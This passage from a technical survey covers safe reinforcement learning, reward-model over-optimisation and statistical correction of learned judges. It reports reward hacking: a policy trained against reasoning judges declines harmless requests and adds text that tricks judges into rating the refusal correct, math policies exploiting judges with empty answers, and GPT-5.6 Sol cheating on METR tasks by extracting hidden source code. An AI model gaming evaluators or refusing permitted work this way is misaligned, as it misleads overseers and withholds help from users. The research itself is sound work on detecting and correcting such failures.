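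The four simulated tasks were pushing a puck within a bounded area, hitting a ball into a goal within a boundary, pushing a fragile object around a wall, and pushing an object past a vase. A failure is anything that would require a person to step in, such as a broken vase. Compared with Uni-O4, the offline-to-online method that FARL extends, FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average. The paper also replaced each learned safety component in turn. The next table gives the average number of episodes with a failure in one million steps:

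| Task | FARL | Simpler risk predictor | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile push | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL also achieved far higher returns than three constrained methods, including CPO, that started from the same offline policy. The paper compares these methods only on return, so it does not show which had fewer failures.

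FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than Uni-O4 over 50 training episodes per task on a real robot arm. The tasks were pushing an object around a wall, pushing an object past an obstacle that a person moved, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. The paper also reports an 11.3% average performance gain, which matches FARL's improvement over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by about 15%, though from lower starting scores. FARL's final scores were higher than Uni-O4's on two of the three tasks.

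The paper's theorem concerns reward and does not bound failures. It assumes that safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones, so it does not cover tasks where a risky shortcut earns more reward. Hundreds or thousands of failures remained in every simulated task, so the recovery policy is better seen as reducing damage than as guaranteeing safety.

### Staying inside the limit with a log barrier

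A log-barrier method changes the training objective so that the policy stays away from the limit. With one cost, it maximises

V(π) + η · log( d − C(π) ).

The bracketed term is the margin between the policy's expected cost and the limit d. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound. The weight η controls how strongly the barrier penalizes a small margin.

In the earlier refund example, with η = 0.02, the best share p of immediate refunds is 0.45. The cost is then 0.09, just under the limit of 0.10, and the value is 0.68, compared with 0.70 at the limit. The barrier in effect gives cost a weight of η/margin. This weight rises from 0.5 at p = 0.3 to the ideal multiplier of 2 at p = 0.45, before any violation. A large update can still jump over the barrier. At p = 0.3 the slope is 0.3, so a step size of 1 would take p to 0.6, beyond the 0.5 that the limit allows.

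Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to human feedback. Their method, ZO-LBPG, estimates how to improve the policy by making small random changes to its parameters and asking people to compare the results. The altered policies exist only to gather feedback, but people still see their output, so they must also respect the limits. Each update has three steps:

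1. People judge whether the current policy's outputs are harmless. The method uses these answers to compute a lower confidence bound on each margin.
2. People compare those outputs with outputs from the altered policies, which gives an estimated direction of improvement.
3. The policy moves in that direction, by a step small enough to use up at most half of any margin.

With probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every policy the method runs stays within every limit. The limits still apply only to averages. The safety theorem assumes that:

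- the operator knows a starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare;
- people's answers depend on the true quality and harm through a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry;
- the operator can generate both outputs in a comparison from the same random seed;
- small parameter changes have a bounded effect on the policy, with known constants;
- whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change would move it away from all of them at once.

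The first test used a simulated problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints. The second used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, but the method could adjust only 8 numbers in a small add-on to the model. The comparison method was the second primal-dual algorithm of Liu, Kline and Wei, which also learns from randomly altered policies.

| Test | Method | Updated policies over a limit | Result |
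|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, low noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.58 below the best reward |
| Simulated, low noise | Primal-dual | 66.6% | 0.08 below the best reward |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | Helpfulness 2.74 |
| Language model | Primal-dual | 43.5% | Helpfulness 2.94 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG achieved a little under two-thirds of the other method's gain, with no measured violation. The smallest measured margin for the language model was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. Each altered language model wrote only one response, so the test could measure only the average margin across these models.

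These results don't test the theorem. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 updates, 1 − Tδ is far below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee at those settings. Chen and colleagues also based the confidence margins and smoothness constants on measurements from the runs. For the simulated problem, the theorem's formula gives a smoothness constant of about 111, but the test used 0.5.

No people took part. In the language-model test, learned reward and cost models both simulated human judgements and measured the outcome. One run needed about 157 million simulated answers to adjust eight numbers.

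### A verified model or a learned classifier

A shield computed from a formal model can fail if the rule is wrong or the model omits something that can happen. Within the model, the proof covers every sequence of actions, including those the policy has not yet tried in training. For a rule such as "no refund before a lookup", the operator can check the model against the order system's code.

An operator who wants to block misleading replies has to rely on a learned classifier, which is an evaluator with a threshold. Its measured accuracy applies to the replies used to test it, but training changes which replies the policy writes. Because blocked replies get no reward and missed ones keep their full reward, training favours harmful replies that the classifier misses, even though no one intends this.

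Suppose 2% of the baseline's replies are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them. Ordinary replies earn 0.5, harmful replies earn 0.9 if they get through, and blocked replies earn 0. If the policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with β = 0.1, each reply's probability changes in proportion to e^(reward/β):

| Policy | Ordinary replies | Harmful and blocked | Harmful and missed | Share of harm caught |
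|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Trained with the classifier | 94.7% | 0.01% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Trained without it | 47.3% | 50.1% | 2.6% | 95% |

When the classifier is part of training, the share of harmful replies that reach customers rises from 0.1% to 5.3%. The classifier blocks almost no replies, which an operator could mistake for an improvement. Leaving the classifier out of training preserves its 95% catch rate in this example, but half of all replies then need blocking. If the operator keeps adjusting the policy until fewer replies are blocked, the adjustments again select for harmful replies that the classifier misses.

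The policy can also learn to exploit errors in FARL's world model, because risky actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe go ahead and can earn reward. A formal model with a missing outcome has the same weakness, but the operator can fix it by adding the outcome and recomputing the shield. Retraining a classifier on the harm it missed gives no comparable assurance about other replies.

To measure missed harm, the operator needs oracle labels on replies that the classifier allowed. In the example, a random sample of 100 such replies from the policy trained with the classifier has a more than 99% chance of containing a harmful reply. The same check on the baseline would find one only about 10% of the time, so a clean result before training is weak evidence about the policy that training will produce.

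## How optimisation exploits a learned evaluator

Training against the harm classifier unintentionally made undetected harm more common. Any learned score carries the same risk. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so selecting the highest-scoring replies favours both.

### Selecting for score also selects for error

Suppose the true value of the assistant's replies and the judge's error on them are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum. The assistant drafts n replies and sends the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Under these assumptions, the average true value of replies with score u is

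u · Var(true value) / ( Var(true value) + Var(error) ),

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove in a slightly more general form. With equal variances, half of a high score is error. The best of 100 drafts scores 3.55 on average, and 1.77 of that is the judge's mistake, even though the judge is right on average over all drafts.

In this model, the true value keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. For it to fall, some errors must be concentrated on bad replies. Suppose one draft in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the judge, and has a true value of −2 and a score of 8:

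| Drafts | Score, no flaw | True value, no flaw | Score, with flaw | True value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.00 | −2.00 |

The exploit appears in 10% of batches of 100 drafts and in 63% of batches of 1,000, and it almost always scores highest when it appears. The score keeps rising as the batches grow. This is over-optimisation, and an accuracy check on the baseline's replies would probably miss its cause, because the flaw adds only 0.01 to the judge's average error on those replies.

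### The 2022 measurements

Finding the point where true value starts to fall takes a very large number of trusted ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

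Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d · ( α − β · d )

reinforcement learning: d · ( α − β · log d )

The coefficients α and β come from fitting each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets the initial rise and β the later decline. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148.

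The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

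Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so an operator can't reuse one method's KL limit for the other.

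The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

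### Newer judges fail in newer ways

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with current models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they used its ratings to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

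As in earlier results, every policy trained against a direct judge approached the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while its gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but neither judge size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and it rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. This would count as success on Gao and colleagues' measure, but when the team read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, all of them used the same trick. The policy declined harmless requests and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as the right response. It also worked on the gold judge, even after the team rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against the trick.

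The trick also worked with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second gold judge is therefore a poor substitute for human labels if it shares the training judge's blind spots. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, which may have passed those blind spots on. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from this reasoning showed the usual decline in gold score.

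A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict the result of training against it. A direct judge with extra scoring guidelines reached 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Training against the direct judge produced the familiar rise and fall in the gold judge's score, while training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that fooled the gold judge as well.

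Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only reward and a hidden rule-based checker to measure true correctness. On hard problems, training exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the less accurate one.

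A flaw matters only if the policy produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step. One that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first, whereas the pattern with the highest pass rate did so in only six of them.

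All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so when most honest attempts fail, a fake that the judge accepts gets a large advantage. In a group of eight, a response gets an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.35 if it is one of seven.

These runs do not show how often such patterns arise naturally. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns, so the team planted them in the fine-tuning data, in about a quarter of the examples for the main runs. Runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

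### When extreme errors are cheap to reach

A small KL divergence limits how much a policy can gain from the evaluator's errors only if extreme errors become rare quickly enough, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and a light tail otherwise.

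For the heavy-tailed case, take all responses with an error above t and raise their combined probability to 10/t, scaling the rest down evenly. Each of these responses adds at least t to the score, so the average score rises by roughly 10 or more, however large t is. The KL cost is approximately

(10/t) · log( (10/t) / original probability of an error above t ).

If the original probability is 1/t³, the logarithm grows slowly while 10/t shrinks, and the cost goes to zero. If it is e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking factor:

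| t | New share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the baseline in all but one of 100,000 responses. If true values lie between 0 and 1, the average true value can change by at most 0.00001, while the proxy reward has risen by at least 10. Under the light tail, even the most efficient shift needs a KL divergence of about 7.6 to raise the average error by 10. (The χ² divergence would make the heavy-tailed shift expensive too, at around 100,000 for the middle row.)

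Errors are much less dangerous when they are light-tailed and independent of true value. In the earlier normal example, the policy that maximises expected score minus β times the KL divergence gains 1/β in both true value and error, so each rises by 2 at β = 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value is unbounded and also light-tailed.

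The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. This failure cannot occur when the judge's scores must lie between 0 and 1, as they do for the assistant's judge.

To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL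 divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

This evidence suggests light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text and measured scores, not errors. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent.

The paper's counterexample shows that a slight dependence of the judge's error on true value can stop true value from growing without limit. True value is normal with variance 1. The judge's errors are normal with variance 4 for replies with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, but a score of 6 is over 300,000 times as likely to come from an overrated mediocre reply as from a reply worth 6. As the required score rises without limit, the average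 true value of the selected replies approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, so further increases in score are almost entirely error. The paper incorrectly states that this average approaches zero.

### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training the evaluator to a very low average error avoids these problems only if the error is low enough for the particular data distribution. For any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error and the policy trained on it still has high regret. Regret is the true value of the best policy minus that of the trained policy.

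A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a policy with large regret, even in the one-step case. Suppose a worthless reply makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples. The reward model scores it 1 instead of 0 and scores everything else perfectly, so its average error is 0.0001. The best reply is worth 0.9. The policy with the highest learned reward always gives the worthless reply, so its regret is 0.9.

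The same arithmetic gives the positive half of the result. If every possible reply has a probability of at least m in the training data and the average error is at most ε, regret is at most ε/m. With m = 0.0001, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001. That may be achievable when there are few possible actions. For 20-token replies with ten equally likely choices at each token, m is 10⁻²⁰ and the average error must be below 10⁻²¹.

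Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Suppose the worthless reply also has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference, and ordinary replies score 0.5. Optimisation raises the worthless reply's probability to 1.5% with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and to 69% with β = 0.05. The penalty helps here only if it is high enough to offset the evaluator's error, and the operator has to set it without knowing about that error.

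### Errors that do no harm

The theorem of Fluri and colleagues concerns the policy reached by fully optimising the worst reward model that meets a given error level. Real training starts from a particular policy and runs for a limited number of steps, so it may never reach many of the model's errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors on a response barely affect training if the response's starting probability is low enough. This is because each response influences the update in proportion to its current probability, even with exact gradients.

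The theorem's threshold for a low enough probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With the model's features scaled to length 1, training for one unit of time divides the threshold by about 22,000, and training for two units divides it by about 485 million. The best-of-n example is consistent with this, since the same rare exploit was harmless with 10 drafts and ruinous with 1,000.

Some evaluator errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The starting policy writes the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Policy gradient reinforces each response in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is about 0.16 for the mediocre response and 0.0018 for the best. The policy therefore learns to favour the mediocre response first. Once it gives that response almost every time, the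 average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has a tiny probability and an advantage of only 0.2, and learning nearly stops. An evaluator that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would prevent this stall.

If the judge wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the trap would disappear and the policy would move straight to the best response. The paper proves that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response starts out rare enough. Through the same mechanism, a bad response that the judge rates as mediocre can also stall training, even though it never outscores the best one.

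The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple softmax policy. To test the idea on real language models, the team trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, with another reward model supplying the "true" reward. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to the theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement in the "true" reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement was below 0.4, and negative in some settings.

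These results explain why reinforcement learning often works with flawed rewards. They offer limited support for a release guarantee, because an operator can't tell which errors are harmless without knowing the true rewards, and an error that is harmless in a short run may dominate the outcome of a longer one.

### A result that depends on how cheating counts

Exploits can distort the measurement of a finished model as well as its training. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The scoring relied on automatic checks, which the model sometimes passed by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained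 the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

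The checks here were programs, not learned judges, but cheating biases a release test the same way in both cases. If a candidate cheats more than the baseline, the comparison of raw pass rates is biased towards the candidate, however many tasks the test includes. Counting cheating as failure corrects only for the cheating that is detected. Any cheating that METR missed would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

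## Estimating a new policy's value with a learned judge

METR could correct for cheating because it had examined the model's own attempts. An operator with a learned judge needs similar evidence when a candidate replaces the baseline, because the candidate writes different replies and the judge may make different mistakes about them. Collecting new replies from the candidate accounts for the change in replies, but having the judge score more of them doesn't correct for the change in its mistakes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) stress in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that the judge's mistakes can change even when the prompts are identical.

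### Three designs

An operator can estimate the candidate's value in three ways:

- Reweight the baseline's logged replies with importance ratios.
- Let the candidate answer the logged prompts, and score the fresh replies.
- Combine both in a doubly robust estimate.

Reweighting logged replies makes sense when nobody can run the new policy. With a language model, generating answers to thousands of old prompts takes little effort compared with grading them, and these new answers need no importance ratios. Evaluating a whole conversation also requires someone to supply the customer's messages, and a simulated customer adds its own errors.

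### Calibrating the judge's scores

Landesberg and Narayan recommend fresh replies, in four steps:

1. Buy oracle labels for a small sample of the baseline's replies.
2. Fit a function f that converts a judge score into the expected oracle label.
3. Let the candidate answer the prompts, and average f over its replies.
4. Buy labels for a small sample of the candidate's replies, and test whether f is right about them on average.

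The simplest version of step 2 is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. A two-stage version first fits a flexible curve, which can also use features such as the length of the reply, and then applies isotonic regression to the ranking that this curve produces. In the example with reassuring replies, the two versions give different answers:

| | Ordinary reply | Reassuring reply | Baseline average | Candidate average |
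|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 0.5125 | 0.8875 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-stage calibration | 0.5125 | 0.3875 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| True value | 0.5125 | 0.3875 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The judge scores reassuring replies higher than other replies, but they are worth less. A curve that can't fall as the score rises has to give both kinds of reply the same value, so the candidate's loss doesn't appear in the estimate. The loss does appear with the flexible curve, but only because the baseline already writes reassuring replies 10% of the time and some of them are labeled.

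### Correcting with the candidate's own labels

The residual of a reply is its oracle label minus its calibrated score. The corrected estimate is

average of f over all fresh replies + average residual over the labelled replies.

Landesberg and Narayan compute each residual with a version of f fitted without that reply's label, so that overfitting doesn't bias the residuals. The second term corrects errors specific to the candidate only if the candidate generated the labelled replies.

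Suppose a new candidate answers 80% of customers just as the baseline does, with a value of 0.50, and gives the other 20% the earlier promise of a courier in five minutes, which has a true value of 0.20 but a calibrated score of 0.85. The operator collects 10,000 fresh replies and labels 200 of them as solved (1) or not (0). If the samples match their expected values, the calculation is:

| Quantity | Value |
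|---|---|
| Average calibrated score | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.57 |
| Average label | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44 |
| Average residual | 0.44 − 0.57 = −0.13 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.57 − 0.13 = 0.44 |

The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 0.36 to 0.52. The operator can be confident that the calibrated score of 0.57 is wrong, but 200 labels aren't enough to show that the candidate is worse than the baseline at 0.50. The candidate still fails a release rule that requires a lower bound near 0.50, which it would have passed easily with the uncorrected score.

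Labels on the baseline's replies would never have revealed the problem, because the baseline doesn't make this promise. Its average residual is zero whether the operator labels 200 replies or a million. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) similarly found, in training experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, that recalibrating the judge on the starting model's outputs did not mitigate reward hacking. Recalibration helped when the labelled outputs came from a distribution designed to limit the trained model's worst-case regret. The paper adds that labelling a policy's current outputs also fails if the judge's errors are concentrated in a rare subset of those outputs.

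### What the benchmark measured

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five policies:

- Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, as the baseline;
- the same model with a different random seed;
- the same model with a different system prompt;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- a model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

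The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the oracle was GPT-5, at about 16 times the price. The next table shows how often each method put a pair of policies in the right order, averaged over different numbers of prompts and labels:

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting of the logs | 38% |
| The same with stabilised weights | 47% |
| Fresh replies, raw judge scores | 91% |
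| Fresh replies, calibrated scores with reply length | 94% |
| Fresh replies and logs combined | 94% |

Most of the advantage over weighting comes from the fresh replies, since raw scores already reach 91%. Four of the ten pairs include the misleading policy, which should be easy to recognise as the worst.

Calibration matters much more for the confidence intervals. A 95% interval around the raw judge average contained the oracle average in 0% of runs, because raw scores were wrong by about 0.08 and the interval allowed only for sampling error. Calibrating the scores but treating f as exact raised the share of runs to between 15% and 52%. The recommended method resamples the data many times, refits f each time, and adds the residual correction. Its intervals contained the oracle average in about 95% of runs. These figures exclude the misleading policy.

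The three ordinary candidates passed the residual test in step 4, but the misleading one failed, with an average residual of −0.31. Its corrected value was about 0.48, versus roughly 0.75 for the others, so the ranking was still right. When a policy fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating with labels for that policy or making no claim about its absolute value.

The benchmark is weak evidence about the smaller, more selective errors that optimisation produces, because a shift of −0.31 is easy to detect and none of the five policies was trained against the judge. The oracle was GPT-5, with the same grading instructions as the judge, so the intervals are accurate for GPT-5's opinion, not for people's. If both models overrate a reply equally, as could happen with the refusal trick that Liu, Yu and colleagues found, the reply's residual is zero.

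A second experiment avoided this problem by using unit tests on 974 generated programs as the oracle. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the calibration passed for two of the GPT-4o variants but failed for GPT-4o mini's own programs, whose calibrated scores were 0.065 too high.

### Why weighting failed

The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of replies when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one reply has nearly all the weight. With the raw weights, it was below 1% of the sample for the three policies that differed from the baseline. For the 405B model, the weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. The identical copy of the baseline should have reached nearly 100% but reached only 26%, which means the token probabilities from the hosting service were unreliable.

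Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge score. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking stayed near chance. A high effective sample size only means that the weights are nearly equal. At 95%, their standard deviation is about 0.23, so the weighted average differs from the baseline's own average by at most 0.23 times the standard deviation of the rewards. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, that is at most 0.046. Smoothing stabilizes the estimates by pulling every candidate's estimate towards the baseline's value.

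The paper attributes this to poor coverage. For each candidate policy, it defines a typical range that contains 90% of the candidate's replies, and only 19% to 49% of the baseline's replies fell inside it. A lower bound on the standard error is 24 to 61 times higher than it would be with perfect overlap. But by the paper's formula, the low share of baseline replies in the range accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. The rest comes from differences in how the two policies distribute their replies within the range.

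Weighting is inaccurate for long text even when the probabilities are exact. In a simulation with exact weights and a medium or large policy change, the share of logged replies in the typical range fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error with fresh replies stayed near 0.01. The combined method did no better than fresh replies alone because the logs added mostly noise. Weighting may still work for short outputs or a choice between a few tools.

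### Other corrections for judge bias

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), from 2023, corrects the raw judge average without fitting a curve:

average judge score over all replies − average of ( judge score − label ) over the labelled replies.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no judgements, this estimate is right on average at any sample size. Its variance with n judged and m labelled replies is

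p(1 − p)/n + ( share of wrong judgements − bias² )/m,

where p is the share of replies that the judge approves and the bias is p minus the true share of good replies. With labels alone, the variance is 0.25/m when half the replies are good. If an unbiased judge is wrong 15% of the time and n is very large, PPI reaches the same precision with 40% fewer labels. If the judge is wrong more than 25% of the time, the operator would do better to ignore it.

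To handle this, PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, which is the right choice in the example with reassuring replies, where a higher score goes with a lower value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, in large samples, PPI++ never has less statistical power than the labels alone. It also cites evidence that PPI can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15 labels.

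An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good replies it approves) and specificity (the share of bad replies it rejects):

true share = ( p + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the estimator to language-model judges. It shows that the estimator remains unbiased when the test replies differ from the labelled ones, if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the reply is good. The same labelled set could then be used to evaluate every candidate policy.

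Training against the judge breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the baseline's good replies and rejects 70% of its bad ones, and half the replies are good. The judge approves 60% overall, and the formula correctly returns 0.50. Now suppose half of a candidate's replies are also good, but its bad ones are more persuasive and the judge rejects only 50% of them. The approval rate rises to 70%, and the formula with the old error rates gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 ≈ 0.67. The candidate is no better than the baseline, but the raw approval rate shows a gain of 0.10 and the corrected estimate shows a gain of 0.17.

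Fiedler (2026) documents such a case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind in the Rogan-Gladen estimate with shared labels (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true gap. Fiedler suggests checking whether sensitivity plus specificity differs between the models, which would have given a clear warning here. On mathematics questions, that check found no clear difference, yet the shared-label estimate still showed a confident gap between two models of almost equal accuracy.

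Calibrated scores can be biased when the share of positive cases differs between the labelled and test data, a problem the Rogan-Gladen estimator avoids. Landesberg and Narayan applied both methods to human preferences between pairs of responses. Their own method, which calibrates scores, gave intervals nine times narrower when the labelled and test data matched. But with 51% positive cases in the test data, its estimate was 0.14 too low when the labelled data had 30% and 0.14 too high when it had 70%. Calibrating on data from a weak baseline may therefore underrate a much better candidate.

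| Method | Labels it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | One set for all policies, if the judge's error rates never change | Magnifies any change in those rates |
| PPI | A set from each policy | Worse than labels alone if the judge is poor |
| PPI++ | A set from each policy | Unreliable with very few labels |
| Calibrated scores | A baseline set and a test sample from each candidate | Pulls estimates towards the baseline's quality |

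*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates a judge within many groups at once, such as answers written by the same family of models. It reports smaller calibration errors even on groups nobody had specified. A group that appears only in the candidate's replies, such as the courier promises, would still need its own labels.

### How many labels a release test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the residuals. To detect an average residual of size Δ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about

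7.85 · σ² / Δ²

labels from the candidate. For yes-or-no labels, σ is often near 0.5. For graded labels that the judge predicts well, it might be 0.2.

| Shift to detect | Labels at σ = 0.5 | Labels at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 197 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 785 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 4,906 | 785 |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. With yes-or-no labels, 50 are enough to detect a shift of 0.20, and 200 are enough to detect a shift of 0.10. If the true shift is −0.05, a test misses it 89% of the time with 50 labels and 71% with 200.

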